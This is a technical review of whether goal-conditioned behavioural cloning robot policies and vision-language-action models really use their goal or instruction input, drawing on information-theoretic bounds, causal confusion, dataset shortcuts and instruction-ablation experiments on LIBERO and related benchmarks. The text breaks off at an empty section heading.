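# Do goal-conditioned behavioural cloning policies use their goal input?

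## Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning and what counts as using the goal

Behavioural cloning trains a robot or other machine by supervised learning from demonstrations. A person performs a task, usually by steering the robot remotely, while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. A neural network then learns to predict the person's action from the sensor readings. The trained network is a policy, which is a rule that maps an observation to an action. Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning adds a second input, the goal, which specifies the task, so a single network can in principle do many jobs with the same arm in the same room, depending on what the user requests.

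A policy can receive a goal as input and make little use of it. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies that complete more than 90% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, and found that they often kept performing the familiar task after the instruction had changed. To work out what went wrong, we need to know what counts as using the goal, which depends on how these policies learn.

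### The loss with and without a goal

Write o for an observation, usually camera images together with the joint positions of the arm, and a for the action the demonstrator took. Plain behavioural cloning looks for the policy π that minimises

L(π) = −E[ log π(a | o) ],

where E is the average over all pairs (o, a) in the demonstrations and π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. The goal-conditioned version has triples (o, g, a) as its data and minimises

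L(π) = −E[ log π(a | o, g) ].

Adding the goal g as an input is the only change to behavioural cloning. *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) motivates this change by noting that people who produce demonstration data often have a goal in mind, stated or not. The loss measures only how well the policy predicts the demonstrated actions, so a policy whose output is the same for every g has a higher loss only where g would have improved the prediction. The next section explains when that happens.

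When the policy outputs a single action instead of a distribution, the loss is a squared error, E‖π(o, g) − a‖², the form that Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019) give in *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*. If half the demonstrations from some observation reach left and half reach right, the best single prediction under this loss without a goal is the average, a reach down the middle that no demonstrator made. Lee and colleagues note that this problem led researchers to losses that can represent several modes of action.

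One such loss, common in current robot policies, is flow matching. Training draws random noise z, mixes it with the demonstrated action as x = (1 − τ)z + τa for a random τ between 0 and 1, and fits a network v by minimising E‖v(x, τ, o, g) − (a − z)‖². At run time the policy starts from fresh noise and follows v step by step to produce an action. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for goal-conditioned cloning. A flow-matching policy without a goal can learn both the left and the right reach, but it picks between them at random.

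An unconditioned policy, which serves as a baseline, learns from o alone and never receives the goal. Masking means blanking the goal at test time in a policy that was trained with it. The two policies may behave differently, because the blanked input may not have appeared in the masked policy's training data.

### Kinds of goal, and hindsight relabelling

The goal, or conditioning input, can take several forms. In driving, it may be a command from a short fixed list, such as turning left at the next junction. It may also be a vector of numbers, as in two simulated tasks of Ding and colleagues. In one, the goal is the three coordinates where a block should end up. In the other, it is four numbers, two for the block and two for the spot where the pusher should stop. The goal may also be an image of the finished state, which *Multimodal Diffusion Transformer* (2024) takes from the end of each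 recorded episode. If the goal is a sentence, as in *Long-VLA* (2025), the loss is the same log-likelihood with the sentence in place of g, summed over the time steps of the demonstration.

These forms of goal differ in how much the policy has to infer. Target coordinates and goal images already show where things should end up. The sentence "pick up the ketchup" gives no position, so the policy has to find the ketchup in the camera image. A driving command is just a label, and a policy can learn what it means only from the demonstrations given that label.

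Goal states and goal images have a practical advantage, which is that nobody needs to annotate them. A demonstration that ends with a bowl on the stove also passed through a moment when the gripper held the bowl in the air, so it is a valid example of how to reach that moment too. Hindsight relabelling exploits this. It takes a recorded step and substitutes, as the goal, a state from k steps later in the same demonstration:

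(o(t), a(t), g) becomes (o(t), a(t), g′), with g′ = o(t + k).

The technique comes from reinforcement learning, where it is called Hindsight Experience Replay, and Ding and colleagues applied it to expert demonstrations. They explicitly assume that the demonstrator took something close to the fastest route, since otherwise the policy learns detours. Lawson and colleagues treat training on future states of the same trajectory as the standard objective.

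Relabelling pairs each step with more goals, but every copy of the step keeps the same action a(t). A policy also needs examples of different actions for different goals given the same observation, and these have to come from separate demonstrations that pass through similar situations and then diverge. Relabelling also leaves out goals that no single demonstration connects to the starting point. Lawson and colleagues report that behavioural cloning averages 31% success on simulated navigation tasks with such goals, where the policy must join pieces of several trajectories. A policy can fail these tasks even if it responds sensibly to its goal.

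### Vision-language-action models

Most of the recent evidence concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's joint readings, and output motor actions. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), most recent models for handling objects predict a chunk of several future actions at once, which limits the build-up of small errors. VLAs differ from other language-conditioned policies in that developers initialise most of the network from a vision-language model (VLM), which has learned from images and text to answer questions about pictures and locate named objects in them.

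VLAs such as π0.5, a frequently tested model from the company Physical Intelligence, are trained in stages. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, trace π0.5 from PaliGemma, a VLM with no robot training, through pretraining on robot data, which produces a base model, to fine-tuning on demonstrations of the benchmark tasks. Fine-tuning on one task or a handful is called narrow fine-tuning. Developers hope that the VLM's knowledge of words and objects survives every stage, but Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, warn that fine-tuning on narrow datasets can erode it.

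### The LIBERO suites

Much of the testing takes place in simulation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced *LIBERO*, a benchmark of 130 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. A program checks whether the episode has reached the required end state, such as the bowl being in the drawer. They built the benchmark to study lifelong learning, meaning how well a policy that learns tasks one after another carries knowledge from old tasks to new ones. Later researchers used it to test instruction following, mostly with four suites of ten tasks each.

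| Suite | What differs between tasks | Example | Does the scene identify the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Where the target bowl stands at the start | Put the bowl beside the ramekin on the plate | Largely yes |
| LIBERO-Object | Which object goes into the basket | Put the ketchup in the basket | Yes |
| LIBERO-Goal | What to do with the same objects in the same places | Put the bowl on the stove | No |
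| LIBERO-Long | Longer tasks with several steps | Put two mugs on two different plates | Largely yes |

Lian and colleagues note that in Spatial, Object and Long each scene corresponds to a single task, whereas in LIBERO-Goal several tasks share one arrangement of objects. *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) lists all ten LIBERO-Goal instructions, which range from opening a drawer to putting a wine bottle on a rack. The first camera image does not show which one applies. In LIBERO-Object, each target appears with its own set of other objects (Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*), so a policy can recognise the task from the layout without the instruction. All ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks end with a bowl on a plate, and the starting positions indicate which bowl.

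Liu and colleagues also compared policies given a language embedding of the task description with policies given an embedding of the task's ID. Language gave no advantage, which shows that a policy can do as well on these tasks with a label as with a meaningful sentence. Their networks were small and predate current VLAs, so we can't assume the result holds for π0.5.

### When a policy uses its goal

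A policy π uses its goal if, with the observation o fixed, changing the goal changes its action distribution to suit the new goal. Whenever two goals g and g′ require different actions, π(a | o, g) and π(a | o, g′) must differ, and π(a | o, g′) must favour actions that accomplish g′.

This definition is causal because a correlation between actions and instructions doesn't show that the policy uses the instruction. If each scene in a test set comes with its own instruction, the actions of a policy that chooses its task from the scene alone will still match the instructions. To find out whether the instruction contributes anything, an experimenter has to change it and keep everything else fixed. For language, the usual test is a counterfactual instruction, which requests a different but feasible task in the unchanged scene.

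Under this definition, the actions need to differ only where the tasks diverge, since "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate" both begin with a reach for the bowl. The condition also has to hold across scenes, since otherwise a policy with one memorised movement per sentence would satisfy it. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), which studies extra instructions on how to perform a task, uses a weaker criterion. If a policy uses such instructions, accurate ones should raise its success, or at least not lower it. Success would also not fall for a policy that ignores them, so this criterion can reveal misuse of the instructions but can't show that a policy uses them.

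Suppose a kitchen table has a mug on the left, a bowl on the right and a tray behind them. The user asks for the mug to be put on the tray.

One policy puts the bowl on the tray because the bowl went there in every demonstration at this table. It ignores its goal, since it would do the same given any instruction or none. This is usually called a visual shortcut, meaning that the policy chooses the task from visual cues that accompanied that task in training.

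Another policy trained on the same demonstrations might respond to the request arbitrarily. The sentence about the mug might change the policy's actions without helping it carry out the request, so that the arm drifts towards the edge of the table or the gripper closes on nothing. Training never paired this table with a second sentence, so the loss did not determine how the policy should respond to one. An experimenter who measures only whether the actions change would count this as use of the goal. Xie and Alanwar found that after instructions were swapped in LIBERO-Object, π0.5 completed neither the scene's own task nor the requested one in 42% of episodes. Some of those episodes may be arbitrary responses of this kind, but a fumbled grasp or a reach to a memorised place would be recorded the same way.

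Now suppose that the demonstrations covered both the mug and the bowl, always with the mug on the left. A policy can then learn to use the sentence as a key that retrieves a memorised task. Asked for the mug, it reaches left and succeeds. If someone swaps the two objects, it still reaches left and picks up the bowl. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, write this solution as π(a | k(g)), where k(g) is the demonstrated instruction closest to g. A grounded policy, on their account, works out what the sentence refers to and locates it in the current scene, so its action depends on both g and o. The lookup can return only tasks from training, so an unfamiliar request triggers a familiar task. The paper describes a fine-tuned π0.5 policy that was asked to put a plate on the cabinet and put the bowl there instead.

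Chen and colleagues make clear that the formula is an idealisation. In their tests, the arm still adjusted to small shifts of whatever object was in the memorised place, so the camera input affected how the arm grasped but not which object it chose.

The last possibility is that a policy follows its goal but lacks the skill to achieve it. For example, it might reach for the mug wherever it stands and then knock it over because its training included few mugs. Fang and colleagues measure goal-following with a grounding rate, the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, even if the task fails. With counterfactual instructions in LIBERO-Spatial scenes, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, had a grounding rate of 70.9% and a success rate of 34.4%. The gripper can touch the right object by accident, so the grounding rate may slightly overstate how often the policy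 follows the instruction, but accidental contact is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

### Why the success rate is not enough

The usual evaluation repeats the training tasks in their training layouts. If the demonstrations at a table only ever moved the bowl, a policy that ignores its goal will succeed there. So will a policy that reacts arbitrarily to unfamiliar goals, because the test uses only the sentence from training. If the demonstrations covered both the mug and the bowl, the lookup policy will succeed with both. All three policies appear to work as intended, and a clumsy policy that does go after the requested object may score lower than any of them.

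LIBERO-Goal is more informative. Its ten tasks share a scene, so a policy that always performs the same task cannot average more than about 10%, and the unconditioned policy of Lian and colleagues scored 9.8%. A success rate above 90% on that suite therefore rules out a policy that ignores its goal, but not the lookup, because the objects stay in the same places.

Robustness tests give limited evidence that a policy uses its goal. Chen and colleagues separate nuisance changes, such as a paraphrase or a new colour, from counterfactual changes, which alter the action that the task requires. A policy that repeats a memorised movement can still succeed after any number of nuisance changes. Counterfactual changes are more informative: changing only the request exposes a policy that ignores its goal, and rearranging only the scene exposes one that selects a memorised movement from the request alone.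 Even these tests rarely give a clear answer. When Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object, π0.5 usually went to the object's training location, but in 42 of 200 episodes it reached the object in its new place. Because the same network can show more than one of these behaviours, it makes sense to measure how often it follows its goal and in what kinds of scene.

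## Why the imitation loss allows a policy to ignore its goal

In many robot datasets, the goal barely helps predict the demonstrated action because the scene already shows which task the demonstrator was about to perform. Information theory gives an exact measure of how much the goal helps.

### The cost of leaving out the goal

Here s is the observation, written o above, and p(s, g, a) is the distribution of observations, goals and actions in the demonstrations. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for a certain outcome, 1 for a fair coin toss and log₂ n for n equally likely outcomes. H(a|s,g) is the average uncertainty about the demonstrator's action once the observation and goal are known.

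The expected log-loss of any conditioned policy π splits into two parts:

E[−log₂ π(a|s,g)] = H(a|s,g) + E[KL(p(a|s,g) ‖ π(a|s,g))].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The best conditioned policy therefore copies p(a|s,g) and has a loss of H(a|s,g). By the same argument, the best unconditioned policy copies p(a|s) and has a loss of H(a|s). The difference between them is

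H(a|s) − H(a|s,g) = I(a;g|s),

the conditional mutual information between action and goal. Mutual information is symmetric, so we can also write it in terms of uncertainty about the goal:

I(a;g|s) = H(g|s) − H(g|s,a) ≤ H(g|s).

The inequality holds because H(g|s,a), the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the state and action are known, cannot be negative when goals come from a discrete set such as sentences or commands. For coordinates or goal images, entropy can be negative, so only the equality is guaranteed to hold. If the goal can be determined from the scene, H(g|s) is zero, and the best policies with and without a goal input have exactly the same loss.

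Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this bound in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* to motivate BayesVLA, a policy trained in two stages. They assume that H(g|s) is at most some small ε and conclude that leaving out the instruction raises the lowest achievable loss by at most ε. Lian and colleagues derive the same bound and call the case where it approaches zero "information collapse". In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeat the BayesVLA derivation and add a claim about how training starts, discussed below.

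The assumption that ε is small needs support. Xu and colleagues point out that a demonstration contains many camera frames but only one sentence, and that frames from demonstrations with different sentences rarely look alike. Only the second observation affects H(g|s), because the goal is redundant when each scene has its own task, however many frames accompany each sentence. LIBERO-Goal also pairs many frames with each sentence, but its ten tasks share a scene, so the first frame leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about the instruction.

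### A goal that never changes

Suppose a robot learns a single task, so every demonstration has the same goal, coded as g = 1. The policy is linear, a = ws + ug + b, where the observation s and the action a are single numbers. The demonstrator always follows the rule a = 0.5s + 2.

On this data the policy outputs ws + (u + b). The demonstrations determine only the sum u + b, and any pair that adds up to 2 fits them perfectly. The policy can therefore ignore its goal (u = 0, b = 2) or depend on it heavily (u = 2, b = 0).

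The training procedure determines the rest. Under squared error, the gradients are

∂L/∂u = 2E[(ws + ug + b − a)g] and ∂L/∂b = 2E[ws + ug + b − a],

and they are equal because g is always 1. If gradient descent starts from zero, u and b grow in step and both stop at 1. Now give the policy a goal it has never received, g = −1. It outputs 0.5s, whereas for g = 1 it outputs 0.5s + 2. Blanking the goal, g = 0, gives 0.5s + 1. The action depends on the goal in every case, but the policy never learned what −1 or 0 should mean. With a learning rate three times higher for u than for b, training would have ended at u = 1.5 and b = 0.5, and the policy would have reacted differently to the same new goals. A penalty on the size of u alone would have driven it to 0.

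The example extends to sentences if the number g becomes an embedding e, a vector of length 1 that represents the training instruction, and u becomes a vector of weights. Gradient descent from zero then yields u = e and b = 1. Given a new instruction with embedding e′, the policy adds e·e′ + 1 to the action, where e·e′ measures how similar the two embeddings are. If the similarity is 0.9, it adds 1.9 instead of the 2 it adds for the training instruction, so the robot does almost exactly what it did before. An encoder might well give similar vectors to "put the milk in the basket" and "put the ketchup in the basket". A policy trained only on the second sentence would then fetch ketchup for both, even though its weights on the instruction are not zero.

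### A few ambiguous scenes

Real datasets usually contain more than one task. Consider 100 equally frequent scenes. In 90 of them the demonstrators only ever performed one task, and in the other 10 they performed two tasks equally often. The uncertainty about the goal is

H(g|s) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 bit per episode.

An unconditioned policy that has mastered all the movements succeeds in every episode from the 90 scenes and in half of the episodes from the other 10, for 95% overall. This assumes that it commits to one of the two tasks; a policy that averaged them would fail at both and score 90%. A policy that uses its goal perfectly scores 100%. An engineer who saw 95% could easily blame the missing five points on bad grasps. Only a breakdown by scene would reveal the 50% success rate in the ten scenes where the goal matters.

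The same calculation works for LIBERO. If its four main suites are pooled, a quarter of the episodes come from LIBERO-Goal and have 3.3 bits of uncertainty each, while the rest have almost none. The average is about 0.83 bits per episode, and an unconditioned policy can succeed at most 77.5% of the time. Lian and colleagues measured an average of 71% across the four suites, which is not far below that limit. So an unconditioned policy can still average fairly well on a dataset that includes a whole suite of ambiguous tasks.

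### Past actions reveal the task

So far the calculation has treated an episode as a single decision, but a policy makes many predictions per episode, most of them after the task has become obvious. In one of the ambiguous scenes, with a mug on the left and a bowl on the right, either task is possible in the first image. A second later the arm has moved left, and the image shows that the demonstrator was going for the mug.

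The chain rule of mutual information turns this into a bound on the whole episode. If the policy sees everything up to the present step, and the goal affects the scene only through the demonstrator's actions, then

Σₜ I(aₜ; g | s₁,…,sₜ, a₁,…,aₜ₋₁) ≤ H(g|s₁).

Over a whole episode, knowing the goal can reduce the loss by no more than the uncertainty about the task at the start. If that uncertainty is 0.1 bit and the episode has 100 steps, the average reduction is at most 0.001 bit per step. A policy that sees only the current frame may face uncertainty about the task more than once, for example if the arm returns to a central position between two parts of a task. Usually, though, the arm's position shows which task is being done.

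This matters at run time because the policy now produces the actions that it later observes. If it ignores the instruction and starts moving towards the bowl, the next images resemble those in demonstrations of the bowl task, so the policy continues with that task.

Researchers knew of a closely related failure before VLAs existed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained with the dashboard in view can predict braking from the light and have a low training loss, but on the road it brakes only if the light is already on. A network trained with the dashboard masked out has to use other cues, such as pedestrians, and it drives well. The first network relies on something that is correlated with the expert's action but did not cause it. The paper calls this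 causal misidentification, though the field has mostly adopted the title's phrase, causal confusion.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input of policies for several control tasks. In the Atari games, they drew it as a small number on the screen. Policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input lowered the loss on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the game score. They also cite a driving study in which a policy given the car's past positions predicted held-out data better (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989) but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The held-out demonstrations contain the same correlation as the training set, so validation loss cannot reveal the problem.

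Wen, Lin and colleagues (*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, 2020) study the special case where the policy repeats the expert's previous action. Their example is a car waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats the last action predicts every step correctly except the one where the light turns green and the driver switches from brake to throttle, but when it controls the car itself, it never starts moving. They expect this "copycat" behaviour whenever the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover past actions from its inputs.

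In one study, researchers cloned experts on six simulated robots, giving each policy the last two observations. They then trained a separate network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. On all six robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For the simulated humanoid, the squared prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. Some clones of a running robot never started moving. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes causally confused policies as having a low loss on recorded data but performing poorly once they control the system.

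Ignoring a goal differs slightly from this failure. The brake light is an effect of the driver's action, whereas the scene and the instruction are both legitimate inputs, and the instruction did cause the demonstrator to choose one task over another. But in both cases the loss gives little weight to the decision that determines the outcome of the entire episode, because that decision takes up only one or a few steps out of a hundred, and another input predicts the remaining steps just as well. de Haan and colleagues argue that switching the brake light on or off and watching the expert would establish what causes the braking. The equivalent for goals would be to give the demonstrator a counterfactual instruction and record the response.

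### Datasets assembled from separate collections

Large robot datasets combine data from many laboratories, each with its own room, cameras and tasks. The best-known example is Open X-Embodiment (OXE), with over a million episodes. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) reports that only 165 of OXE's 182,158 distinct tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset. A policy that recognises the laboratory from the background can rule out almost every task in the collection.

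Their theory covers two sub-datasets that each make up half of the data. Let u stand for the factors that should determine the action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v for the ones that should not, such as the camera viewpoint. Within each sub-dataset, u and v are independent. The paper measures the correlation between u and v in the pooled data by the normalised mutual information, 2I(u;v)/(H(u) + H(v)), which runs from 0 for independent factors to 1 for factors that determine each other.

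Suppose the sub-datasets have no value of u and no value of v in common. Then the viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from, and so does the instruction. The two factors share exactly that one bit, so I(u;v) = 1. The entropy of u in the pool is the average of its entropies in the two halves plus 1 bit for the choice of half, and likewise for v. Substituting gives

normalised mutual information = 4/(C + 4), where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂).

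C measures the variety inside the sub-datasets, summed over both factors and both halves. The table assumes that this variety is spread evenly.

| C | Values of each factor in each sub-dataset | Normalised mutual information | Uncertainty about u once v is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 12 | 8 | 0.25 | 3 bits |

The last column, which follows from the same formulas, connects this result to the earlier bound. If u is only the instruction and v is everything the scene reveals about it, this column is H(g|s). It equals the average of H(u₁) and H(u₂), so it rises only when each laboratory records a wider range of tasks. Wider variation in viewpoints raises C without raising H(g|s). For example, if each laboratory records one task from 64 viewpoints, C is again 12 and the normalised mutual information is again 0.25, but every viewpoint still identifies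 its task with certainty, so a policy can ignore the instruction without increasing its loss. Varied viewpoints may still make this shortcut harder to learn, because the network has to associate 64 views, rather than one, with each task, but the formula does not measure how hard the shortcut is to learn.

Xing and colleagues also state a bound for sub-datasets that overlap, which becomes zero when the two halves share all their values. The bound does not hold in general, because its proof assumes that a shared value has the same frequency in both halves. Suppose both halves contain the same two instructions and the same two viewpoints, but the first instruction and the first viewpoint each have a frequency of 90% in one half and 10% in the other. The bound is then 0, but the normalised mutual information is 0.32. Overlap removes the correlation when the frequencies match, so the practical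 advice to share tasks and viewpoints across sub-datasets still makes sense if their frequencies are similar.

Treating scene and task as independent within each sub-dataset is also an idealisation, as the paper's own examples show. In one OXE sub-dataset, people's activity changed the background as the robot moved on to another segment of its tasks. Another sub-dataset consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks. In such cases the scene predicts the task better than the formula implies.

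### From a small gain to an ignored goal

This does not prove that a trained policy will ignore its goal. A gain of 0.1 bit is small but not zero, so the policy with the lowest possible loss uses the goal wherever it helps. In the example with 100 scenes, that policy succeeds every time.

The papers on VLAs fill this gap with an assumption. Xu and colleagues argue that a policy that ignores language is simpler and adds only a little loss, so training ends up at such a policy. Lian and colleagues go further and claim that vanishing mutual information prevents the model from learning any dependency between action and instruction beyond what the scene provides. This claim is too strong, because I(a;g|s) describes the demonstrations and does not limit what a network computes for inputs outside them. In the single-task example, I(a;g|s) is zero and the trained policy still responds to its goal.

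Lian and colleagues also present the argument through Bayes' rule,

p(a|s,g) = p(a|s) · p(g|s,a) / p(g|s).

When the scene determines the instruction, the fraction equals 1 and the goal drops out, but only for pairs of scene and instruction that occur in the data. For a counterfactual instruction, p(g|s) and the numerator are both zero, so the fraction is undefined. The derivation therefore doesn't show how the policy behaves when someone asks for something new in a familiar scene, which is the case that matters most to a user.

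Experiments on image classifiers provide a good deal of evidence that training favours simple solutions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case, in which a simple and a complex feature each predicted the label perfectly and networks of several architectures relied exclusively on the simple one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proposes that once a network has learned one feature well enough to classify an example, that example contributes little further gradient for learning other features. If a robot policy learns to recognise the scene early in training, episodes in unambiguous scenes would then teach it little about the instruction.

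But a goal that matters in some scenes is a different case from a fully redundant feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the predictor that minimises

(bits to describe the predictor) + N × (excess bits per training example),

where N is the number of examples. For the best unconditioned policy, the excess is I(a;g|s). If the goal-using policy takes K more bits to describe, it wins once N is greater than K/I(a;g|s). With 0.1 bit per episode and K = 1,000, the switch comes at 10,000 episodes. If the scene always reveals the task, the switch never comes, no matter how much data someone collects. Marty and colleagues found that small networks classifying coloured digits changed features in the order that this formula predicts. Nobody knows K for a VLA, so the formula explains why a small gain can eventually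 be enough but not when.

A policy may also learn to use the goal only in the ten ambiguous scenes. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) describes networks that behave like multi-level decision trees, where a simple feature handles the subgroups it predicts and more complex features keep their predictive power. Such a policy would score 100% in the example above and still bring the familiar object when someone requested a new one in any of the other 90 scenes. Its excess loss is zero, so the compression argument gives no reason to expect it to use the goal in those scenes.

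It is also unclear which solution is simpler. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work had no general, rigorous definition of a feature and relied on artificial datasets where the choice of features was obvious. With ten fixed instructions, a sentence is effectively a ten-way label, which looks easier to learn than recognising a scene from pixels. The claim that relying on vision is simpler is based on the number of inputs used, but a policy that reads the label and ignores the background also leaves out part of its input.

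The scale of the inputs may matter more than their complexity. In a linear analysis, Xing and colleagues show that the first gradient step from zero is proportional to the covariance between each input and the action, so an input that varies over a larger range gets a larger weight. Suppose the correct action is +1 or −1, the goal input equals the action, and an equally simple scene cue equals three times the action. Gradient descent from zero ends with a weight of 0.1 on the goal and 0.3 on the scene, so the scene contributes 0.9 of the action and the goal only 0.1. If someone then requests the other task in the same scene, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the robot does the old task almost unchanged. Xing and colleagues found that in OXE the image features of different sub-datasets lie further apart than the text features, which would favour the scene, although the internal scaling of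 a deep network could change that.

### Where training starts

The examples above started from zero, but VLAs start from a pretrained network. In a = ws + ug + b, if pretraining on two tasks has produced u = 3 and b = 0, the goal g = 1 adds 3 to the action and g = −1 subtracts 3. A developer then fine-tunes the policy on a single task with g = 1, where the demonstrators' actions require an offset of 5. The gradients for u and b are again equal, so each rises by 1, to u = 4 and b = 1. For g = −1, the policy still subtracts 3.

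The policy kept its response to the other goal even though the fine-tuning data contained no information about the goal. A deep network shares its weights far more widely than this policy does, so training on one task can disturb its response to others. The loss does not reward or penalise keeping the old behaviour. How much of it remains depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights, which the mutual information bound does not determine.

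A pretrained VLM does not fully solve the problem. In many VLAs, a separate network called the action expert converts the VLM's features into movements, and it usually starts from random weights. Xu and colleagues argue in *APT* that gradient descent from a random action expert tends towards the vision-only solution, and that the resulting gradients also damage the VLM. They therefore train the action expert without language first and add the instruction in a second stage. They reason that if the policy still ignored language in that stage, it could lower its loss by using the instruction, so the gradient would push it to do so.

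This reasoning applies equally to ordinary joint training. A jointly trained policy that ignores language can also lower its loss by using the instruction, and in both cases the loss can fall by at most I(a;g|s). The bound alone therefore cannot explain why this gain would be enough in one procedure but too small to matter in the other. Starting from a trained action expert may well help, but the reason would have to be in how optimisation proceeds, which only experiments can show.

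One of their comparisons suggests that a policy can learn to use its goal even when some of its weights start out random. In a simulated pick-and-place benchmark with random layouts and instructions, a version of their model with a randomly initialised action expert, trained jointly with the VLM, succeeded in 88% of trials with familiar objects. Each scene contained four objects, so a policy that ignored the instruction would have chosen the right one about a quarter of the time.

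### Goals that carry information but little gradient

A policy can also ignore an input that it couldn't predict from the others. In the example by Wen and colleagues, only the traffic light shows when to set off, yet a copycat policy ignores it. Similarly, a policy may ignore a goal that matters at one step in a hundred because, although the demonstrations contain the information, most of the gradient comes from steps that don't need it.

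Networks with several kinds of input may also rely on one of them more than the data warrant. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) defines a conditional utilization rate, which estimates how much a network benefits from one input given the other, and proposes that training greedily favours one input. When the difference between the two inputs' rates is close to 1 or −1, the network benefits from only one of them.

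The choice of loss affects the incentive too. Under squared error, leaving out the goal costs

E‖E[a|s,g] − E[a|s]‖²,

the squared distance between the average action for each goal and the average over all goals. That depends on how far apart the actions are as well as on how uncertain the goal is. Take two equally likely target positions on a table. If they are 40 cm apart, the policy that aims for the midpoint misses by 20 cm and pays 400 cm². If they are 4 cm apart, it misses by 2 cm and pays 4 cm². The goal resolves one bit of uncertainty in both cases, but the loss gives a hundred times less incentive to use it when the objects stand side by side, although grasping the wrong mug is just as much of a failure.

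Flow matching also weakens the incentive to use the instruction. When τ is close to 1, the mixture x is almost all action, so the network can infer from x whether the demonstrator went left or right, and the instruction adds almost nothing. The instruction improves the prediction mainly at small τ, where x is mostly noise. At run time, the policy has to choose between left and right at small τ, but only a fraction of its training examples have small τ.

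## Experiments that vary the training data

Altering the demonstrations, retraining and comparing the results is the most direct test of whether policies take the shortcuts that the loss allows. The simplest alteration is to leave out the instructions.

### Policies trained without instructions

In three pilot experiments, Lian and colleagues trained an unconditioned policy on camera images alone and compared it with the same model trained with instructions. The model was a VLA built on Qwen3-VL, a VLM with four billion parameters.

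The first experiment used RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid robot performs 24 tabletop tasks, such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it. The unconditioned policy succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the conditioned policy in 47.8%. With 50 trials per task, each average covers 1,200 trials, so the gap is about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance. The conditioned policy's score also comes from the published results of starVLA, the software used for both policies, so the two policies were not trained side by side.

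Differences on individual tasks were larger than the averages suggest, and went in both directions. The unconditioned policy did better on ten of the 24 tasks and worse on 13. It succeeded 26% of the time at moving an object from a plate to a bowl, against 60% for the conditioned policy, but 70% of the time at putting a bottle in a cabinet, against 46%. Gaps of over 30 points are unlikely to be chance with 50 trials, so instructions probably helped with a few tasks.

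For the second experiment, Lian and colleagues trained one policy of each kind on all four LIBERO suites.

| Suite | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The unconditioned policy fails only in LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks share a scene, as the information bound predicts. Its performance drops less in Spatial and Long, but these drops are still too large to be chance over 500 episodes per suite. Perhaps some layouts look so alike that the instruction helps the policy tell them apart.

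The experiments show only that language was not needed, though Lian and colleagues describe the results as an "illusion of instruction following". A policy trained with instructions on LIBERO-Object could rely on the layout, the instruction or both, and it would score close to 99% in every case. The success of a second policy that was never given instructions does not show which of these the first one learned. When Xie and Alanwar swapped the instruction for a new one, π0.5, which also scores above 98% on that suite, carried out the new instruction in 28% of episodes.

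The third experiment used real demonstrations from two large collections, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. The unconditioned policy reached a training loss of 0.13, about 60% higher than the conditioned policy's 0.08, though Lian and colleagues call the two comparable. Both losses include variation in the demonstrators' movements that no instruction could explain, so the 0.05 difference roughly estimates what the instructions contribute. Even a small average difference can result from large errors at the few steps where the robot commits to a task. If anything, the losses suggest that instructions in these datasets are informative.

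They then tested both policies on four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, in SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates the real scenes. The unconditioned policy almost never succeeded, while the conditioned one succeeded in 55.2% of trials. Lian and colleagues regard the near-zero score as their key evidence for the visual shortcut, since a policy that fitted its training data fairly well failed once the scenes looked different. That is a fair reading of the unconditioned policy, but the conditioned policy did far better under the same change of appearance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it had ignored its instructions. However, training without text may also have damaged the VLM's ability to recognise objects in unfamiliar images, so the result doesn't prove that the conditioned policy used its instructions to choose the task.

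### A visual cue that the policy never learned

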